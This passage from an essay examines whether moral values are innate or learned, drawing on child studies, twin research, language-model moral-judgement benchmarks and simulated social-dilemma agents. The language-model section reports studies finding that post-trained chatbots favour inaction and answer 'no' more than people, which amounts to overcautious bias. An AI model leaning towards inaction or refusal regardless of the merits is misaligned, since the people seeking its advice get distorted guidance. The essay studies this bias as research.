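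But people in these experiments often settled on a rule about doing after a single example, which is faster than the size principle can explain. An innate bias could explain this. In 2017, Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested another possibility, that people expect such rules because most of the rules they have learned were of that kind. Participants who first learned three rules that also forbade allowing an outcome were more likely to read a fourth, unrelated rule as forbidding allowing too. So experience can shape the bias, although the study doesn't show that experience created it.

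The participants were adults with decades of experience with rules. Real scoldings also aren't a random sample, because parents mostly correct what small children actually do, and a toddler has few chances to wrongly allow something to happen. A child who treats the scoldings as random will sometimes be more confident than the evidence justifies. The distinction between doing and allowing is also related to, but not the same as, Mikhail's distinction between means and side effects. Still, Mikhail's argument depends on the evidence being too limited for a child to work out the rule, and the size principle shows how five examples can considerably narrow down the possible rules.

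The learner must be able to tell doing from allowing from the start, or it couldn't consider both rules. It must also recognise a scolding as evidence of a rule and not just as noise from an angry adult. Neither ability is specific to morality. The calculation also doesn't explain why the child would *follow* the rule after working it out.

### Learning how much other people count

A lot of morality consists of weighing people's interests against each other, and societies differ in how they do it. Hiring your brother is corruption in one place and a duty in another. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of how a child could pick up the local version. The model treats a moral outlook as a set of weights on other people's welfare. In a simplified form:

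*U* = *R*(self) + *w*₁*R*(brother) + *w*₂*R*(stranger)

*R* is how well things go for each person, and *U* is what the person tries to increase. If a woman gives up something worth 2 to her so that her brother gets something worth 3 to him, a watching child can infer that *w*₁ is more than 2/3. If she then refuses the same exchange for a stranger, *w*₂ is probably less than 2/3. The child can now guess how she would act in a situation the child has never seen. The model also pools observations across people, so observations of one woman and her brother contribute to its estimate of how people in that society treat relatives. This allows it to infer general principles from a few noisy observations.

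A child who knows other people's weights still has to form its own, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two motives. Learners move their weights towards those of the people they care about, which would explain how parents pass on their outlook. Learners also try to make their principles fit their feelings about particular people. For example, someone who befriends a member of a group she used to disregard may start to give more weight to everyone in that group. The second motive is needed because copying alone only averages the values already present in a society, and couldn't produce a change as fast as the recent one in attitudes to same-sex marriage.

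The model assumes its most important ingredient, the capacity and inclination to put *some* weight on other people's welfare. The paper treats this as part of the universal core of human morality, which children don't have to infer. The model also assumes that the learner already cares about certain people, since otherwise it would have nobody whose values it wanted to share. A nativist could accept all of this. The paper even compares its approach to theories of language in which grammatical principles are innate and experience only sets their strength. Pope and Turner would need to explain how a learner first comes to put any weight on others' welfare, while Byrnes would point to sympathy and approval reward.

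Studies of children in different societies fit this mixture of common and local elements. In 2015, Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children, aged 4 to 15, in seven societies. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets, and if that child rejected it, neither got any. By middle childhood, children in every society rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did older children also reject divisions that gave them more than their partner. Resentment at getting less therefore seems to develop almost everywhere, and it needs no special concern for justice. Discomfort at getting more appears to depend much more on what children learn from those around them.

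### Do children have to learn what a norm is?

The statistical models give the child rules to choose between, but they don't explain why children look for rules or why they mind when somebody breaks one. Many psychologists think humans have innate machinery for this. Their evidence includes experiments in which two- and three-year-olds learn a new game and then protest, without being told to, when a puppet plays it wrongly.

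The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that two sets of mental processes lead people to comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. The first set is innate but general, and many other animals have it. It includes learning from reward and from things that occur together. The second set consists of explicit thoughts about what people ought to do. These processes are specialised for norms, but Heyes thinks each child builds them from reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through conversation with adults who already have them. On her account, culture passes on both norms and the ability to think about them.

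She uses reading as a comparison. Nearly all practised readers have a patch of cortex, in much the same place, that responds to written words, and damage to it can leave a person unable to read fluently. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so the patch can't have evolved for reading. If schooling can produce a specialised brain area in a predictable position, finding specialised circuits for norms in an adult wouldn't show that those circuits were innate.

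That is a good argument about what counts as evidence, but it doesn't show that thinking about norms develops the way reading does. One difference is that many societies have had no writing, while anthropologists know of none without norms. In 2022, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues reported on 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, who learned a sorting game and then watched another child break its rules. Children in all eight societies intervened, though how often they did so, and in what way, varied a great deal. Both Heyes and a nativist would expect this result. Heyes can explain what the societies share by pointing out that every society corrects its children, and a nativist can explain how they differ as the effect of learning on an innate tendency.

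Heyes's position also allows for innate social motives. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she accepts that evolution made humans more tolerant of each other than other apes are, more interested in faces and voices, and more responsive to social rewards, but she doubts that it gave them specialised ways of thinking. If she is right, that is a serious problem for Mikhail's position but not for Byrnes's.

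### The heritability of values

Researchers use twins to estimate how much genetic differences contribute to differences in values. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4, the usual estimate of its heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 40%. The home they share accounts for another 20%. The remaining 40% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude, which critics dispute.

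Most human traits are moderately heritable. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Political ideology is close to that average. In 2014, Peter Hatemi and colleagues analysed data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and attributed roughly 40% of the differences in ideology to genes.

The results for moral values are less consistent. In 2017, Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence that people's scores on Haidt's moral foundations were heritable. A few years later, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates studied two samples of twins, using a method that separates lasting concerns from the noise in single questions. They estimated heritability at 49% for concerns about harm and fairness, and 66% for concerns about loyalty, authority and purity. Noise in questionnaires lowers heritability estimates,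 so the higher figures may be closer to the truth, but relying on either study alone would be rash.

Geoffrey Miller thinks findings like these count heavily against shard theory. He argues that if values come from experience and a few crude rewards that everyone shares, differences in adult values should mostly reflect differences in upbringing. But genes matter a good deal, and the family home often seems to matter little. He adds that heritability tends to rise as children grow up. In a large British study of twins, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin found that genes accounted for 32% of differences in helpful and considerate behaviour at age two and 61% at age seven. If genes only set up a reward system before birth, Miller would expect their influence to fade as experience accumulates. He also cites brain imaging that shows genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex, including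 the parts that Pope and Turner describe as starting out close to random.

Pope and Byrnes reply that they expect values to be heritable because people inherit different reward functions. Byrnes also offers an explanation for why heritability rises with age. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who can't be an authoritarian as a child because she has been sheltered from those ideas. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she has probably come across the ideas and found that she likes them. On this account, people with similar innate rewards gradually come to hold similar views.

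Research on politics gives this explanation some support. In 2009, Hatemi and colleagues reported that genes had no detectable influence on political attitudes during childhood and adolescence, while the home had a large one. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in people's early twenties, among those who had left their parents' home. That is about when someone like Alice could start choosing her own company. Innate opinions that mature at about twenty would also fit these results, but that explanation is much less plausible.

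The evidence about the cortex is less of a problem for shard theory than Miller suggests. Byrnes accepts that genes lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring, which biases each area towards learning certain kinds of pattern. He compares this to an image-recognition network, whose layers are arranged before training, although its weights start out random. Turner makes a related point that mathematical ability is heritable even though our ancestors faced little pressure to do algebra, so genes probably affect it through general features of learning.

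Heritability can't reveal how much innate machinery people have, because it is a ratio of differences:

*h*² = *V*(genes) / *V*(total)

Heritability is *V*(genes) divided by *V*(total), where *V*(genes) is the variation that goes with genetic differences and *V*(total) is all the variation in the group. It doesn't reflect innate features that everyone shares equally, such as a liking for sugar. If evolution had given everyone the same 5,000 moral rules, those rules would contribute nothing to heritability, but values that depended on a single innate liking for approval could be highly heritable if the strength of that liking varied.

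The small effect of the family home is easy to misread for a similar reason. Twin studies nearly always compare people within one country. If all the parents in a country teach their children that slavery is wrong, that teaching may be the whole reason people there believe it, but it will explain none of the differences between them. Heritability also changes with circumstances. When people's environments become more alike, the share of the remaining differences associated with genes increases, even though nobody's genes have changed.

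The twin studies therefore show that inherited differences affect people's values. This rules out the theory that everyone starts with the same rewards and that upbringing explains all the differences in their values. It doesn't help decide between Miller's specialised adaptations, Byrnes's social rewards and Pope's view that people differ in how rewarding or unpleasant they find sugar, pain and company.

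### Children whose brains were injured early

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, as babies. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man's brain when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable, educated families, with brothers and sisters who had no such problems, and their intelligence was normal.

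As they grew older, both lied and stole, and punishment made no lasting difference. Neither had lasting friendships or showed much guilt. The woman had a baby and dangerously neglected its needs. When Anderson's team gave them moral dilemmas to discuss, they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, at a level more typical of a ten-year-old. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also begin to behave badly, but they can usually still explain the rules and why they matter. The damaged area seems to help people learn morality, and much of that knowledge seems to survive if the damage comes later.

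Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a larger group in 2014. People injured in childhood or adolescence were more willing than others to approve of breaking rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. People injured as adults rejected such actions about as often as healthy people did. Not every early injury has these effects. In ten published cases that Paul Eslinger and colleagues reviewed in 2004, the effects varied with the part of the prefrontal cortex that was damaged. Published cases may also be unrepresentative, because doctors are more likely to write about patients who get into serious trouble.

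These cases count against the view that a good home is enough, because the patients had one. But they don't show that the damaged area contains moral rules, or anything specific to morality. Anderson's patients also did badly in a card game that requires players to learn to avoid packs with large wins and even larger losses. They may have had a general difficulty in using past consequences to guide their actions. A child with that difficulty would learn little from scolding or from a friend's disappointment, whether evolution had supplied a moral grammar, a few social rewards or neither. The injuries are therefore compatible with all three positions. Byrnes would add that the prefrontal cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, so damage there is little evidence of how many drives the hypothalamus holds.

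### Children who seem not to mind

Some children with no known brain injury show little guilt, little concern for other people's feelings and shallow emotions, which psychologists call *callous-unemotional traits*. These traits come closer than the brain injuries do to testing Byrnes's prediction that a child without the usual social rewards could understand people without caring about them.

Genes contribute a lot to callous-unemotional traits. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. They estimated the heritability of very high levels of these traits at 67%, and detected no influence from the shared home. They also estimated the heritability of bad behaviour at 81% in children with these traits and 30% in children without them.

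Understanding other people and caring about them seem to be separable. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys, some of whom had psychopathic tendencies, which include callous-unemotional traits, and some of whom were autistic. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had no particular trouble working out what other people were thinking, but said they cared less about the people they might hurt. The autistic boys found it harder to work out what others were thinking, but cared about victims as much as other boys did. Several brain-imaging studies have also found that the amygdala responds less to frightened faces in children with callous-unemotional traits. Byrnes thinks the amygdala helps to connect what people learn about others with their innate reactions.

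This is probably the best evidence from human development that knowledge of other people doesn't automatically produce concern for them. It fits Byrnes's account well, but it isn't a clean test. Many of these children also learn less from punishment, so lacking a social reward may not be the only way their learning differs from other children's. Their concern for others is usually low rather than absent. Pope could also say that they have a weaker crude reward, such as the pleasure of seeing a smile, which needn't involve anything as elaborate as simulating somebody else's feelings.

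The traits also don't show how large the innate equipment is. A genetic difference that weakened one reaction to distress could change a child's whole moral development, whether the child's reward system takes ten lines of code to describe or ten thousand.

Upbringing can still alter how inherited tendencies develop. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children and their biological and adoptive parents. They reported in 2016 that toddlers showed more callous-unemotional behaviour if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, even though most of the children had had little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk had much less effect on children whose adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them.

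## What language models show about learning ethics from text

Every child in these studies had human genes, so the studies don't show what a learner without human instincts could pick up about right and wrong. A language model comes closer to that. During pretraining, its learning algorithm adjusts weights only to improve prediction of the next word, and it does this in the same way for recipes, computer code and quarrels between friends. Nobody designed it for social or moral life. If a model can still distinguish a fair bargain from a swindle, that ability came from its training text or from post-training.

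Many researchers used to doubt that this would work. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that people expected to have to write a moral theory into the machine, or to find some equivalent of the way humans learn morality. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a set of test questions about ideas such as justice and duty. A year later, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a model that gave verdicts on everyday situations after training on a large collection of people's moral judgements. General-purpose chatbots now handle the same sort of question without a separate system for ethics, and recent research is mostly about how good and how consistent their answers are. (Acting on those answers is another matter.)

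### Advice compared with an expert's

*The Ethicist* is a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch gave 20 of these questions to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The newspaper had published all 20 after the model's release, so GPT-4's training data probably didn't include Appiah's answers. The researchers also showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that its advice would read like his.

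They then asked 187 people to judge the advice without telling them who or what had written it. The group included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students, and members of the public. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice, and their ratings showed no reliable difference between Appiah and GPT-4. Others read both answers and picked GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their result could easily be due to chance.

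Earlier studies gave the models a clearer lead. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, describes one by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which 900 people compared Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of GPT-4o, a later model. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, and found no difference in nuance. However, Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the Appiah columns used may have been in GPT-4o's training text. Good prose may also have helped the models. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with those of students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the model's advantage to how it wrote. The lead was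 smaller when Meincke's team matched the style, as one would expect if the reply is right.

Ratings measure what readers find useful or convincing, and readers can be wrong. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues tried a stricter method in 2025 with MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas. For each, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover, and an automated judge compared a model's answer with the checklist. Strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of the checklist.

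Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair to the models, because someone writing a checklist tries to think of everything, while someone answering a question usually follows one line of argument and leaves things out. So they asked models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers. Checklists by Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81%. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow by the test's own rules. When they had these criteria rewritten, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 71% to 89%.

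These figures probably overstate the models' ability. The models' checklists contained many more points than the philosophers' lists, which gave them more chances of a match. Language models also did the rewriting and the matching. Nobody gave the original task to people, so we don't know what a thoughtful person would score. But even if the true figures are much lower, the phone-sized model's result is surprising. Knowing which considerations matter in a dilemma seems to be one of the easier things to learn from text.

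### Stronger biases than people's

Language models can agree with people on average but differ greatly from them in particular cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to predict how people would rate 60 actions. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, so the models put the actions in roughly the right order. But the predictions clearly differed from those averages for 52 of the 60 actions, and the models tended to rate good actions as better and bad actions as worse than people did.

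Models also differ from people in how they treat inaction. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In nine, self-interest conflicted with the common good, as when someone decides whether to save water in a drought, and the models chose the generous option more often than people did. In the other 13, a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

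In a second experiment, with 474 people, the team reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models leaned towards "no" whatever it meant, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People didn't have this bias. The models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, which the team also gave to 491 people.

Omission bias is close to the distinction between doing and allowing, which some nativists regard as innate. If language models learned the bias from pretraining text, that would suggest children could learn the distinction too. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version that developers had turned into a chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither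 did one further trained on data from psychology experiments. The strong biases therefore seem to come from post-training, perhaps because people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious ones. The study covered only one family of models, and a pretrained model may answer less decisively, which would make a bias harder to detect. Even so, a chatbot's moral judgements are not a reliable sample of what pretraining alone can teach.

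Newer tests show that the biases differ a lot between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) describes each dilemma in two ways. In one example, a deer is badly injured and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless you stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will give the instruction in the first version and do nothing in the second. A model that does nothing in both lets the deer live in the first and die in the second, so its answers don't reflect a consistent view on whether the deer should die.

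Across 218 such pairs, eight models chose to do nothing in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% with 8 billion weights to 11% with 70 billion. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed, so these rates are higher than ordinary dilemmas would give. They also didn't test any people. In both versions, doing nothing means answering "no", so a model that merely favoured that word would appear to favour inaction.

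Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tries to separate a model's opinion from its taste in answers. Suppose we put two questions about the same action to a model, first "Do you approve of it?" and then, in a new conversation, "Do you oppose it?" Let *p*₁ be the probability that it says "yes" to the first question and *p*₂ the probability that it says "no" to the second. Both answers favour the action, so a consistent model should have *p*₁ = *p*₂. Then:

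opinion = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂

If *p*₁ is 0.3 and *p*₂ is 0.9, the model's opinion is +0.2, slightly in favour of the action, and its bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". Anyone who asked only the first question would think the model was against the action.

Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from three companies and collected 1.35 million answers. He also changed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Every model showed some bias, but the kind differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended reasoning switched off, had a total bias of −0.91, mostly towards the word "no" and otherwise towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary test. With neutral labels, it tended to give the affirmative answer to either question, approving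 when asked whether it approved and opposing when asked whether it opposed.

This seems to count against the idea that models have learned moral values, since a value is a fairly stable disposition. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about their moral judgements did not hold up. But Huang also found that when models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their ratings changed little with the wording. The decisions they wrote in their own words mostly agreed with those ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a method from economics that tests whether a shopper's choices fit a consistent set of preferences. Of nearly 40 models, several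 chose as if they had roughly stable moral preferences. So at least some models have fairly steady moral opinions, and a yes-or-no question is a poor way to find out what they are.

### Trolley cases and the moral grammar

Language models have no moral grammar of the kind that Mikhail thinks is innate, yet they reproduce some of the human pattern in trolley cases. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers each from GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. When asked for advice about diverting a runaway train from several people towards one, GPT-4o recommended diverting it in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%. It never recommended pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the train. o1-mini recommended diverting the train in 99.2% of its answers and pushing the man in 40.1%.

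The two models' answers differ greatly on how often to sacrifice someone, but both models, like people, treat pushing the man as much harder to justify. *A moral Turing test* describes a similar effect in two versions of GPT-3.5 on a wider set of dilemmas, some involving harm in person and some harm at a distance.

However, the trolley cases are among the most famous examples in moral philosophy. The training text contains the cases, the usual verdicts, and long discussions of the difference between a means and a side effect, none of which toddlers have read. A useful test of Mikhail's argument would need new cases, and a model whose training text contained the scoldings and excuses that children hear but no philosophy. Until somebody runs that test, the trolley results show that a general learner can pick up the pattern from people who already judge this way, but not that it could work out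 the rule from a child's evidence.

### The instincts behind the text

The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence from language models. The people who wrote the training text already had whatever innate equipment humans have. If evolution gave them sympathy, that sympathy helped to produce the condolence letters, apologies, novels and arguments on Reddit that the model learned to predict. The model could then reproduce what people's instincts led them to write without having any instincts itself. Similarly, someone born without a sense of smell can learn from books that people find rotten eggs disgusting. They might even become good at guessing which other smells people dislike, but we wouldn't conclude that people's disgust comes from reading.

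A language model does well even though its algorithm and reward have short descriptions, because it learns from an enormous amount of text. But if innate drives shaped that text, the model has learned some of the information in the human reward function from it. A child might still need to inherit that information genetically.

A defender of general learning can answer that children are in the same position as the model. They hear "it's her turn now" many times, see adults apologise, and listen to stories in which greedy people come to a bad end. Human instincts helped shape what those adults say and do, just as they helped shape the text the model learned from. If a model can learn what people consider fair from what people say and write, perhaps a child can learn it from parents, and it wouldn't also need to be in the child's genes.

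I find no good answer to this as far as moral *knowledge* is concerned.

 

The reply is much less convincing about concern for others. The boys with psychopathic tendencies in Alice Jones's study grew up in the same culture as other boys, and they seem to have gained the knowledge from it without as much of the concern. The reply also leaves open where the culture came from, because the first people to have norms had nobody to learn them from. Norms might have come from innate sympathy, or from repeated dealings between people who each wanted something. Language models can't help us decide between these, because all the text they learn from comes from people who already had norms.

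### How many words a child hears

Even if children and language models both learn from culture, children get far less of it in words. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) says current models are usually trained on trillions of words.

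| Learner | Words of experience |
|---|---|
| A child up to age 13, at 2 to 7 million words a year | 26 to 91 million |
| A model in the smaller BabyLM track | at most 10 million |
| A model in the larger BabyLM track | at most 100 million |
| A current large language model | trillions |

A model trained on just one trillion words has encountered between 11,000 and 38,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old. With that much text, a learner can succeed with little innate help. The model may have read hundreds of discussions of a dilemma that a child meets once. The success of large models is therefore weak evidence that a child could learn the same things without innate help.

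The comparison counts only words, though. A child also sees faces, feels pain, takes toys and has toys taken away, and can ask questions and try things out to see how people react. A parent's words about a toy the child has just snatched may also teach more than the same number of words from a stranger's blog.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is the main attempt to find out what a general learner can do with about as many words as a child encounters. Researchers compete to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), the organisers' text imitates what a child takes in up to about age 13 and consists mostly of transcribed speech.

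Small models have done well on grammar. One test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best model trained on 100 million words came within 2.5 percentage points of the human score. Mikhail modelled his argument about morality on Chomsky's claim that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate constraints. If a general learner can come close to human performance with a child's number of words, Chomsky's claim looks weaker, and so does the comparison Mikhail draws from it. However, the better models tended to use more computing, often by going through the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences only once.

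The same models did badly on another test, EWoK, which measures knowledge of the world by asking which of two situations makes more sense. Its topics range from spatial relations to social ones such as helping and hindering. Guessing would give 50%, and most of the small models scored close to that. The best reached 58.4%. The organisers suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge, or that current designs pick up grammar more easily than facts about things and people. Their published table gives only an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the models did better on social topics than on spatial ones.

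Adding other kinds of experience hasn't yet made much difference. Some teams gave their models pictures as well as text, and others let a small model learn by exchanging text with a larger one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for this year's round, reports that none of the picture models beat the organisers' own example models, and none of the interactive models beat those trained on text alone. These results probably reflect the methods more than how children learn, since exchanging text with a larger model is a poor substitute for living with a family.

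None of the challenge's main tests is about morality. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) likewise has tracks for understanding language, modelling human cognition and Chinese characters, but none for moral or social judgement. There seem to be no published tests of moral judgement in a model trained on a child-sized amount of text. This is a serious gap, because such a test would be direct evidence on whether the language a child encounters contains enough information to learn common moral rules. But the results would be hard to interpret at present. A model that can barely tell a sensible situation from a nonsensical one might fail a question about blame because it didn't understand what had happened.

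### Imitating without wanting to

Steven Byrnes has a different reason for doubting that we can learn much about children from language models. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he argues that models and children imitate in fundamentally different ways. After pretraining, a model outputs the word it predicts will come next. Predicting what a kind person would write is therefore the same operation as writing it, so the model imitates people automatically.

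A child who watches her father hammer in a nail is in a different situation from a pretrained language model. Her brain learns to predict what she will see and hear, but to hammer a nail herself she has to send commands to her arm muscles, and no simple rule converts those predictions into commands. She might also understand what he is doing but prefer to play with the box of nails. Byrnes concludes that people imitate because they *want* to, and that this desire comes, directly or indirectly, from past rewards. He adds that the brain keeps expectations separate from desires, while a pretrained model has no obvious distinction of this kind.

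Millidge holds a version of the general-learning view in which much of human morality comes from learning to predict what other people say. A good objection is that this kind of learning is enough for a language model to produce polite and considerate sentences, but it would only teach a child to predict what polite people say. Something else would have to make the child want to be polite. Byrnes thinks that people absorb the habits of those they admire because innate social drives make this rewarding.

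But the difference doesn't show that the drive to copy has to be social. A child who copies the way her brother opens the biscuit tin gets a biscuit, and many rewards like that could teach her that copying is generally worthwhile. Pope and Turner could accept everything Byrnes says about imitation and still say that ordinary rewards supply the motive. Their account would have more trouble explaining why children copy the clothes and slang of older teenagers, which doesn't earn them a reward like a biscuit.

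Post-training makes language models a little more like people, because they then learn from rewards as well as from prediction. But Byrnes points out that when people rate a chatbot's answers, the reward reflects the preferences of adults, not the innate drives that helped to form those preferences. In his example, an innate drive behind laughter might involve certain hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, whereas an adult's sense of humour depends on years of experience. A chatbot that gets high ratings for its jokes has learned from the adult's sense of humour. Likewise, one that gets high ratings for considerate advice has learned from people who already value consideration, so it can't show that a learner would reach the same values from crude rewards such as sugar, pain and a few smiles.

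### Pope's contrast after the results in mathematics

Pope noted that GPT-3 was poor at multiplication and that the language models of 2022 were far from producing original physics like Einstein's, yet they arguably handled social situations more deftly than many people do. People also find social life easier than physics, and Pope argued that we don't need a specialised brain to explain this.

The second half of that contrast is now badly out of date. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A month later, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that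 a computer can check, although OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. These results are in mathematics, not physics, but they don't show a human-like weakness in abstract thought.

Pope attributed the resemblance between brains and networks partly to deep features that all general learners share. If that were the main reason, we might have expected the resemblance to last longer than four years. A simpler explanation is that people write about each other all the time, and that early models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Newer models write long chains of reasoning first, and developers reward them for correct final answers. People still find mathematics hard, so we can learn less about the human brain from models' weakness at it in 2022 than Pope supposed.

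His main conclusion doesn't depend on the weakness, though. Models acquired a great deal of social skill without specialised machinery for it, and they still have it. Their mathematical ability also supports his view that general learners can go far beyond what anyone designed them for. Einstein's physics, which had astonished Yudkowsky, is less surprising if fairly general learning can move from ordinary conversation to research mathematics.

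The way models improved at mathematics may matter more to the question of how values are learned than the improvement itself. A computer can check a proof or a numerical answer, so developers could reward models for exactly what they wanted. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model cares about someone, so developers rely on the judgement of people who already care about others. Byrnes thinks evolution faced a similar problem in humans and solved it with rewards that depend on how other people seem to feel. The progress in mathematics shows how much a well-chosen reward can add to what a general learner gets from text, though it doesn't show that Byrnes is right.

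## Whether cooperation and norms arise in agents trained only by reward

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their moral knowledge may partly reflect human instincts. Researchers can avoid this problem by training agents in small simulated worlds. The agents are neural networks that start with random weights, see a small picture of their surroundings and never read human text. The researchers choose the reward function, so they can add or remove one social term, retrain the agents and compare the results.

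These worlds are far simpler than the one a child grows up in. An agent typically moves around a grid, collects apples and can fire a beam at other agents. People also design the games, and some of the social rewards are based on research on human behaviour. But the experiments are useful here because an agent can't pick up fairness from a culture that already has it.

### What self-interested agents learn

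In a *social dilemma*, each player is tempted to act selfishly, or *defect*, but all the players do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each.

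Cooperating in real life usually takes many actions and some skill. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore studied what they call *sequential social dilemmas*. These games last 1,000 steps, and whole ways of behaving, rather than single actions, have payoffs like those above.

In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a while. An agent can remove the other for a time by hitting it twice with a beam. This earns no points directly, but it leaves all the apples to the agent that fired. When apples were plentiful, the agents learned to fire less. When apples were scarce, or removal lasted longer, they became highly aggressive.

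In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, hunt a third, the prey. A wolf that catches the prey gets a reward, and if the other wolf is nearby, both get a larger one. The wolves learned to hunt together more when the bonus for doing so was larger. Some found each other first, then looked for the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. They needed no reward for each other's success, because hunting together gave each of them a larger reward.

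Making the agents better learners didn't reliably make them more cooperative. Larger networks led to more aggression in Gathering and more teamwork in Wolfpack, probably because aiming a beam and coordinating a hunt are both hard to learn. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. This makes sense in Gathering, since removing a rival only brings a reward later.

### Adding a dislike of inequality

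Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested groups of five agents in two harder games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean polluted water, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly in both games.

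The team then added a term from a 1999 model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of *N* players, player *i* has the reward

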